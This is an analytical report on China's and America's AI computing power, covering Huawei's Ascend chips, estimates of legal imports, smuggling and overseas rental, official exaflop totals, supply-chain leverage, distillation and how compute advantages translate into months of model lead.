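It is well established that Chinese chips can handle large-scale inference. They can probably also handle large pretraining runs, though only ones far smaller than the largest American runs. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model on the scale of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending mostly on utilisation and failures. The same number of Nvidia GB300s might need five days. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

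### Horinger and the sites that may follow

A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia gives a more concrete idea of what Ascend chips could train. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site had 81,000 H100e in August 2026, about 7% of the size projected for Colossus 2. One building was running in June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. The estimate is based on satellite images of cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available when each building opened.

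If all of Horinger worked on one training run for 100 days at 35% utilisation, it would perform

8.1×10^4 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 2.4×10^26 FLOP,

about half as much as Grok 4's training run and 24 times as much as Meituan's.

The site would probably achieve less. Huawei reports 30% utilisation for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. Horinger's 81,000 H100e would take about 100,000 chips if they were all 910Cs, or more than 200,000 if they were all 910Bs. More chips mean more failures and more communication, so Cunningham assumes that large Ascend clusters make progress for only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. Combined with 30% utilisation, that would reduce the total to between 0.8×10^26 and 1.6×10^26 FLOP. Horinger also has a mix of the two chips in separate buildings, which would make a single run harder to coordinate. The 910C has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point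 numbers that let newer chips train faster.

Huawei's weaker chips use more electricity and cost more for the same amount of computing power. Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $50,000 per H100e.

Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 104,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building with Ascend 950s should open. DeepSeek is reportedly planning a larger project in Inner Mongolia, with about a gigawatt of power at Ulanqab, that would partially open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

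According to Bloomberg's sources, DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in the region. They would equal about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger in August, and would need less than a third of a gigawatt if they used as much power as Epoch AI expects for Horinger's new building. But the order is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei may take more than a year to deliver it. DeepSeek plans to use the chips mainly to run its models and does not currently plan to train on them.

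## Which country controls most of the hardware?

Published estimates of China's share of the world's computing power range from 5% to 26%, and none puts China ahead of the United States. The estimates differ largely because they count different parts of China's supply. China's own factories make only some of the AI hardware that Chinese companies use. The companies have also imported chips legally, bought smuggled ones and rented others in foreign data centres.

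Pilz and colleagues grouped machines by the country they are located in. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in their dataset and China had about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but they think the distribution is broadly representative.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100 equivalents. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

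Timing explains part of the difference between 15% and 5%. The world's stock tripled in 2025, which would have cut China's share from 15% to 5% if its own stock had not grown. But China's stock did grow, so the rest of the difference must come from what the two counts include and from errors in a small sample.

Two other estimates count all the chips Chinese companies can use, regardless of location or owner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on China and technology in April 2026, estimates 2.8 million H100e. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. The highest share is an older figure from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government institute, which credited China with 26% of the world's computing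 power in June 2024, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024).

| Estimate | Date | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, in The Star | June 2024 | 26% | Computing power of all kinds |
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 15% | AI supercomputers in China |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | About 14% | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, and chips rented abroad |
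| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | October 2026 | About 10–12% | The same |

The last share assumes a world stock of 40 to 45 million H100e, the extrapolation made earlier for the end of September 2026.

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the best-documented channel, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk, relying mostly on Epoch AI's data, estimates that they totaled about 460,000 H100e up to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 395,000 to 570,000. Nvidia could legally sell the A100 to China until October 2022. It then sold the A800 and H800, export versions with slower links between chips, until American rules banned those too a year later. After that it designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth.

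Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100e, but according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference, which means running a finished model. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, China's legal imports would equal about 1.7 million H100s instead of 460,000. The choice of unit therefore affects this estimate more than any uncertainty about the number of chips does.

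Nvidia and Huawei can also both seem to lead the Chinese market because some figures count chips and others measure computing power. By one count, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of the 4 million accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and Huawei supplied 812,000. But if most of Nvidia's chips were H20s or weaker, they added perhaps 330,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, while Huawei's added around 450,000. Epoch AI finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed.

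China's legal chip imports have since nearly stopped. The United States now allows some sales of the H200, which counts as a full H100e. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* reports that American officials called the number shipped by July 2026 "trivial". China has in effect blocked H200 imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* says that many H200s are reportedly stored in Hong Kong, and China could let them in from there. Only 460,000 of them would match the computing power of all the earlier legal imports.

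### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling have to extrapolate from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the number from both the supply side and the demand side.

The first method starts with chips reported in indictments and by journalists to have left the legitimate supply chain, a total of almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, a range across which the estimate varies eightfold. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

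The second method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000, and the final estimate combines the results of both methods.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the chips counted by the first method. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e, but they may not all be in China. An estimate based on so few cases can change quickly. ChinaTalk raised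 its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public.

Other estimates are lower but well within the same range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built on that estimate to reach 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumed that more of the chips were recent models. It also borrowed part of its method from Grunewald and Fist, so the three estimates support each other less than they seem to.

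Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may also appear in the known cases, but a gap of this size makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

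Even 1.6 million smuggled H100e would be 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Smuggling matters much more to China than to the global balance, since the median estimate is that it supplied about a third of the compute inside the country. Some of that compute may be hard to use in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service smuggled chips.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also send its code to a data centre in Malaysia and use chips that it could not legally import. This was generally lawful until the United States restricted it in November 2026. Such remote use is the least certain part of the supply, because cloud companies don't disclose how much of their capacity Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk asked the four main American providers, and none would disclose the amount.

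ChinaTalk's April estimate was about 1.03 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up known and suspected clusters, then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest cluster counted is a site in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead starts from global sales and finds that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were commercially available to rent. Chinese companies could have rented at most that much, and they had to share it with every other customer.

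The Institute for Progress, like ChinaTalk, estimated about 1 million H100e for 2026, and it expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* raised its figure only slightly, to about 1.2 million. Yet it found that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, had added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. If 1 million had already been in use in April, the November total should have been higher. The April estimate was probably too high, or it included clusters that weren't running yet.

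The number of rented chips is uncertain, but they are newer than most of the chips in China and are grouped in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up about a fifth of China's total supply, but a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models. It also cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

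The delay in sending data between China and chips abroad hardly matters for large training runs, as a reader pointed out after ChinaTalk doubted in April that distant chips would be much use for them because of it. During training, the chips exchange data with each other inside the building, and the developer in Beijing or Hangzhou only has to send instructions and collect results. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

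### From 1 million to 4.6 million

Epoch AI's figure for Chinese ownership and the Institute for Progress's figure for Chinese access differ by more than a factor of four, but most of the gap disappears once the missing channels and the production of 2026 are added:

| Part of the supply | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips in Epoch AI's ownership count, end of 2025 | 1.1 million |
| Chips from smaller Chinese designers, sold by the end of 2025 | 0.2 million |
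| Chinese production in 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 0.7 million |
| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | 1.0 million |
| Total | 4.1 million |

The second line is there because Epoch AI's China category includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk found another 200,000 H100 equivalents from companies such as Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head.

That leaves 0.5 million H100e unexplained. According to Hindustan Times, the Institute for Progress attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggling. That would be about 0.9 million H100e, 0.2 to 0.3 million more than Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. Smugglers could easily have brought in that much during 2026, since Epoch AI estimates that they brought in 480,000 in 2025. The remaining 0.2 to 0.3 million could be extra Chinese production or error. This remainder would be larger if the Institute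 for Progress counted only chips available by October, because that would exclude the last quarter of the year's production.

The uncertainty in the parts is much larger than this remainder. The total would be 3.3 million H100e with the lowest plausible values for smuggling and rental, and 5.8 million with the highest. ChinaTalk's November figures point towards the top of this range. If 1.2 million rented H100e are a fifth of China's supply, the total is about 6 million.

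ChinaTalk had also checked its original figure of 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI companies need for their work, and reached almost the same number. This method involves a lot of guesswork, as its author says, so the close match is partly luck. The match still makes a hidden stock several times larger less likely, because there would have to be enough work to use the extra hardware.

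The forecast of 8.8 million for 2027 looks doubtful. The Institute for Progress expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of it, or 5.7 million H100e. Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million of those, and the other 2.9 million would be inside China. That is about twice what legal imports and smuggling had brought in by late 2026, so China would have to obtain roughly another 1.5 million in about a year. The forecast also came before the November restrictions on renting.

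### Official totals and "dark" compute

China's government publishes national totals for AI computing power in exaflops (10^18 operations a second). In April 2026 the industry ministry announced a total of 1,882 exaflops. The claim that China has thousands of times more computing power than outsiders can see comes from *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post article in The Star.

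The comparison was with the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Dividing 1,882 exaflops by 6,000 gives about 0.3 exaflops, which must be roughly the combined score of the Chinese machines on the list at the time. But the ministry's total is for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, while the TOP500 ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic. According to the article, the two aren't directly comparable, and the ministry's total would be between 120 and 230 exaflops on the TOP500 standard. That reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between roughly 400 and 700.

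Most of the remaining gap reflects China's decision to stop submitting machines to the TOP500 list. LineShine entered the list in June with 2.2 exaflops, which alone would have cut the original ratio from 6,000 to about 750, even though China's hidden capacity had not shrunk. The same calculation would also give the United States an enormous dark pool. Its five largest cloud companies owned about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. These provide 14,000 exaflops at 16-bit precision, more than 3,000 times the combined TOP500 score of the three American exascale machines.

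The official totals are more useful when converted into chips. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives an earlier total, 788 exaflops in June 2025, and states that it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. At that precision, one exaflop is about 1,000 H100s. If the later totals use the same precision, they convert as follows:

| Date | Official total (exaflops) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
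| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| Announced in April 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

China's official figure for the end of 2025 comes from a government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, and 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) gives the latest figure. Outside estimates for chips inside China at the end of 2025 add up to about 2 million H100e, including smuggled ones. The official total is slightly lower, which makes sense if owners of smuggled chips don't report them. China's own figures therefore roughly confirm the outside estimates and don't reveal a large secret stock.

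The government's figures aren't precise enough to confirm more than that. The September 2026 total was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025. Reaching 1,590 by December 2025 would have taken more than 500,000 H100e in three months, about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei made that year, so the government probably changed its definition or began to include more data centres. The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur use a different baseline. Their projection for 2026, reported in Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025. If some owners report speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros, the true capacity is lower than the reported totals.

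CAICT's 26% share for China is a poor measure of AI hardware. CAICT counted 246 exaflops in China in June 2024, which implies a world total of about 950. But chip companies had already sold AI chips equivalent to around 2 million H100s by the end of 2023, or 2,000 exaflops at 16-bit precision. CAICT must have used a higher precision or missed most of the world's AI chips. Much of China's capacity was also idle, with privately held servers using less than 5% of their processors' capacity, according to a government research centre cited by The Star.

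Officials now expect nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030. At 16-bit precision, that would be about 10 million H100 equivalents, half of what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

### Location, ownership and use

One chip can count towards several countries' totals. For example, an Nvidia GPU in Johor, Malaysia, may belong to a Singaporean company and train a model for ByteDance, a Chinese company. Malaysia can seize the chip or cut off its electricity, the owner can end the lease, and ByteDance decides what the chip computes.

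Location matters most in an emergency. A government can requisition chips for a national project, or inspect a data centre to enforce a treaty, only on its own territory. About three-quarters of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset was in the United States. China could lose access to the million H100e it rents abroad within days of a serious conflict, and would then have to rely on the chips at home.

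Malaysia has become important in this sense without designing or owning many advanced chips. The Gulf states could too, because they have money and energy, and by the Carnegie estimates the United Arab Emirates can build a large data centre about as quickly as the United States can. But Gulf governments need American permission to import American chips, so they would have little control over how many more they get, even though they would physically control the ones they already have.

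Owners of AI chips choose their customers and keep the profits, which pay for more chips. They also answer to the government of the country where they are headquartered, even when their machines are elsewhere. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in November 2026 after American officials expressed concerns. Because five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, the American government has influence over machines well beyond its borders.

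The compute a country's developers can use is a better guide to which models they can train this year than the compute the country owns, and by that measure China's position is better than its 5% share of ownership suggests. But training also depends on how much compute a single developer can bring together in one place. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16-fold, according to ServerNews. The advantage in total compute is smaller, at most about ninefold even if American companies could use every chip that Chinese companies can't. The gap is probably wider for training because many of the chips in China's total are too weak or too scattered for large training runs.

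Control over hardware is also easiest to lose when a country uses the hardware without owning it. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, could go from about six months between major releases to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A consultant Lin quotes says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly stockpiled Nvidia chips, which smaller companies couldn't afford to do.

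### Power over the supply chain

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea own few AI chips, but they have great power over how many anyone else can get. The Netherlands has this power through ASML, Taiwan through TSMC, and South Korea through SK hynix and Samsung. Any of the three could slow the growth of the world's compute stock more than a country that owned a tenth of it could.

In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. American companies design the processors counted in the US figure but rely on TSMC to manufacture most of them, a dependence that labels such as "American production" obscure.

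The United States has power over the hardware supply chain because foreign suppliers depend on American technology and customers and usually comply with American rules. American and allied equipment controls have kept SMIC's processes near the 7 nm generation, according to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. In November 2026, Washington closed a loophole for chips made abroad. In response, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung began to pause shipments to Chinese companies including ByteDance and Baidu, ChinaTalk reports, citing the Financial Times.

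China's progress with its own factories will gradually weaken this power, but more slowly for memory chips. The Chinese company CXMT has only recently started making HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, according to Hindustan Times.

Because supply-chain power affects only future chips, it is decisive over several years but weak in a crisis that lasts weeks.

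Dependence on Taiwan also makes the American lead less secure than it appears from the ownership figures. If a blockade or war stopped production there, American companies would keep the chips they had but lose most of their new supply. Huawei would lose much less because SMIC makes its current processors in China. The United States would start the crisis with several times as much compute as China, but China would have the larger share of the remaining chip production.

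## Does more hardware give a country better AI?

More hardware seems to give a country better AI, but a very large advantage in computing power has so far given the United States a lead of only about half a year. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much training compute as China, and that leading Chinese models were about 6.5 months behind. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It attributes the 6.5-month difference between the expected and actual leads to distillation, or training on the outputs of a better model.

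### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose Chinese developers always have a sixteenth of the compute that American developers have, and that both use equally good methods. Effective compute (raw compute × algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of *g* each year in both countries. Chinese developers reach today's American level once their effective compute has grown 16-fold, so

lead in years = ln(16) / ln(*g*).

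If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, *g* is 15 and the lead is 2.77 / 2.71 years, or just over 12 months. A lead of 13 months corresponds to a *g* of about 13. With slower growth, the same ratio is worth more time:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | *g* | Lead from a 16-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 16.5 months |
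| 4× | 3× | 12 | 13.4 months |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 12.3 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 8.5 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large changes in hardware have only a small effect on the lead. When *g* is 13, each doubling of the ratio adds about three months. Starting from a ratio of 16, the United States could lose half its chips and still keep three-quarters of its lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses the same arithmetic to compare distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Cutting the lead from 13 months to 6.5 has the same effect as cutting the ratio from 16 to 4.

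If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the hardware advantage should be worth only 8.5 months, as the last row of the table shows. That leaves only about two months to attribute to distillation, which weakens the Institute for Progress's argument. Some of the tenfold gain may also come from distillation, which would make the two explanations hard to separate. The prediction also depends on which compute ratio is used. The American advantage in total compute is at most ninefold, which would be worth about ten months when *g* is 13. The predicted lead could therefore easily be nine months or 16, and the share that distillation removes is even less certain.

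### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

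Eight points in four months is close to the recent pace of the leading American models. GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. That is a gain of two points a month.

Open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups, though news reports often treat them as one. Alibaba keeps its large Qwen 4 model closed, while the American company Thinking Machines lets anyone download its Inkling 2 Mini. But the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so the Chinese lag in early 2026 can't have been much longer than four months on this index. The seven-month average is probably higher because it covers a longer period, including the 14-month gap.

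The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found in 2026 that the gap had narrowed. According to NDTV, it found that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A general comparison can hide a larger lag in one skill. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest American models.

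By November 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models may have started to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts that it could grow to as much as nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making distillation harder. The latest measurement in the article, credited to Epoch AI, puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released the stronger Fable 5.2, so the gap has probably widened a little since that measurement.

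Stanford University's *AI Index* gives a much smaller-looking number. It found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the two models had ratings of 1,503 and 1,464. As in chess, only the difference between ratings is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any model. The 39-point difference means users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This suggests that the two are similarly pleasant to use for everyday questions, but most of those questions are too easy to show which model could carry out a week of difficult research.

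All the estimates in months are based on release dates, but American companies often use their best models internally for some months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to the lag for this reason, which is a personal estimate. The measured gap can also shrink by months on the day a Chinese company releases a model, then grow again until the next release. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means very little.

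### What companies do with their chips

The formula treats each country as one developer that spends all its compute on training. In practice, many companies share a country's chips, and most of those chips do other work. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies needed at least 431,000 H100e to serve users and run services such as recommendation and surveillance systems, but only about 128,000 H100e for training and research. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly half of it for research and development. Even if the 128,000 estimate were several times too low, Chinese companies together would have less compute for training and research than OpenAI.

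Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has argued that China already has enough compute to build leading models because its companies can join more chips together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American laboratory does, which is hard when they are competing with each other. The individual companies are also small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

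Chinese AI companies have fewer chips than American ones, but they also have fewer customers to serve, which partly makes up for the gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they presumably need a smaller share of their chips to serve paying users. An American company with 16 times as many chips may therefore have less than 16 times as many available to develop its next model.

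### DeepSeek and the value of efficiency

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed it had cost about $6 million to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Many investors concluded that AI needed far fewer chips than they had thought.

The $6 million covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's spending on research compute as they later did at MiniMax (23%) and Z.ai (12%), DeepSeek's research compute would have cost $26 million to $49 million in total. This is still cheap, but much less surprising given that American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars on training.

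DeepSeek's engineering was still original. Its Multi-head Latent Attention compresses what a model has to remember about a conversation, so each chip can serve more users. DeepSeek also trains with 8-bit numbers, which saves memory and computation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reduces computation by using only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Cunningham estimates that pretraining it took about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of what Grok 4 used, but this estimate rests on an assumed amount of training text because Moonshot hasn't disclosed the real figure.

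The shortage of chips may have caused these innovations. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank, thinks it pushed Chinese developers towards different parts of AI development. That is plausible, since a company short of memory has more reason to save it. But a shortage also limits how many ideas a company can test. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose argument ChinaTalk repeats, sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find better methods faster than companies with more.

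An efficient method also helps anyone who adopts it. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. If a new method halves the compute that everyone needs, the ratio between the two countries stays at 16, and the lead it implies doesn't change. Efficiency narrows the gap only when Chinese developers keep a method to themselves, or when it helps small training runs more than large ones. DeepSeek's results are therefore good evidence that a skilled team can get close to the leaders on limited hardware, but they give little reason to think that more hardware wouldn't have helped. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

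Followers gain from more than published papers. ChinaTalk calls the whole advantage "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind another rider. By waiting some months, a follower can pay much less than the leaders did for datasets and practice tasks. It may also acquire the leaders' methods through hiring or theft. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation alone.

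### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation has become more valuable as developers have moved compute into reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one good solution it can learn from. Once it has learned, a rival can get a good solution by asking it once, and so avoid part of that computation.

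DeepSeek showed that distillation works by training a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The Institute for Progress used experiments like this one to estimate how much distillation helps China, but they are weak evidence for that estimate. DeepSeek owned the larger model and could see everything it generated, while a company that distils Claude must use an ordinary account and is trying to improve a model that is already strong.

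The best evidence of scale comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million. If the average message contained 1,000 tokens, which is a reasonable guess, the total would be 180 billion tokens, or about half a percent of the text used to pretrain Meituan's LongCat 2.0. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it is a lot for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and write code.

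Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and wants Congress to punish industrial-scale distillation as severely as breaches of the chip controls. China's government has rejected the American charge of "aggressive and malicious" distillation, ServerNews reports, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. In July talks with American officials, however, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times.

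Distillation is a standard technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about taking other companies' outputs on a huge scale without permission. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese companies and universities using American models to build training data for Qwen and other systems. This is better evidence of distillation than Chinese models sometimes calling themselves ChatGPT, which they could have learned from the large amount of ChatGPT's writing on the web. But the documents mostly concern small, cheap models for industry, so they don't show how much the strongest Chinese models owe to distillation.

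Other specialists' guesses are close to the Institute for Progress's. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap, which Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, also expects it would be bigger. These are expert judgements that nobody has yet tested.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and try harder to detect distillers. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. If distillation really is worth six months, these defences should cause Chinese models to fall noticeably further behind during 2027. The result will be hard to interpret, because the United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips at almost the same time. Distillers may also find ways around the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude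 through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a rival can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes while writing it, and can run the code to check that it works before training on it.

ByteDance offers another test of how much distillation matters. Founder Zhang Yiming has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was fear of the White House, and another was Zhang's view that copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead. ByteDance has more chips than most Chinese developers. If it keeps pace with Chinese rivals that do distil, distillation probably matters less than the Institute for Progress thinks.

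### If AI systems do the research

Today's lag developed while people were doing most AI research. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that hardware will matter much more once AI systems do that research, because the country with more chips can run more of these systems.

The earlier formula for research output, whose two inputs are researchers and compute, shows why this could be true. Suppose two countries have the same number of human researchers, but one has 16 times as much compute for experiments. If AI replaced the researchers, that country could also have 16 times as many researchers, because AI researchers would run on chips too.

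| Research output of the country with 16 times the compute, relative to the other | Elasticity of ½ | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of human researchers | 1.9× | 6.3× |
| AI researchers in proportion to chips | 16× | 16× |

Much of the extra hardware may sit idle if human researchers can't think of experiments fast enough to use it. When AIs do the research, the supply of researchers grows along with the hardware, so it no longer matters how easily one can replace the other.

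A research advantage could then widen the lead. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year in the United States and threefold in China, while training compute grew fivefold in both. After one year, a 16-fold US advantage in effective compute would grow to 53-fold. At China's rate of progress, the US lead would grow from about 12 months to about 18.

The table assumes that 16 times as many AI researchers make 16 times as many discoveries. They would probably make fewer, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and might repeat each other's work. The table also assumes that AI can replace human researchers entirely. If AI still needed human judgement for some essential part of research, the result would lie between the two rows. Finally, the table assumes that discoveries stay in the country that makes them, but followers have so far recovered much of the American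 lead within months. An American company could slow them by keeping its best models to itself, but then it couldn't sell access to those models.

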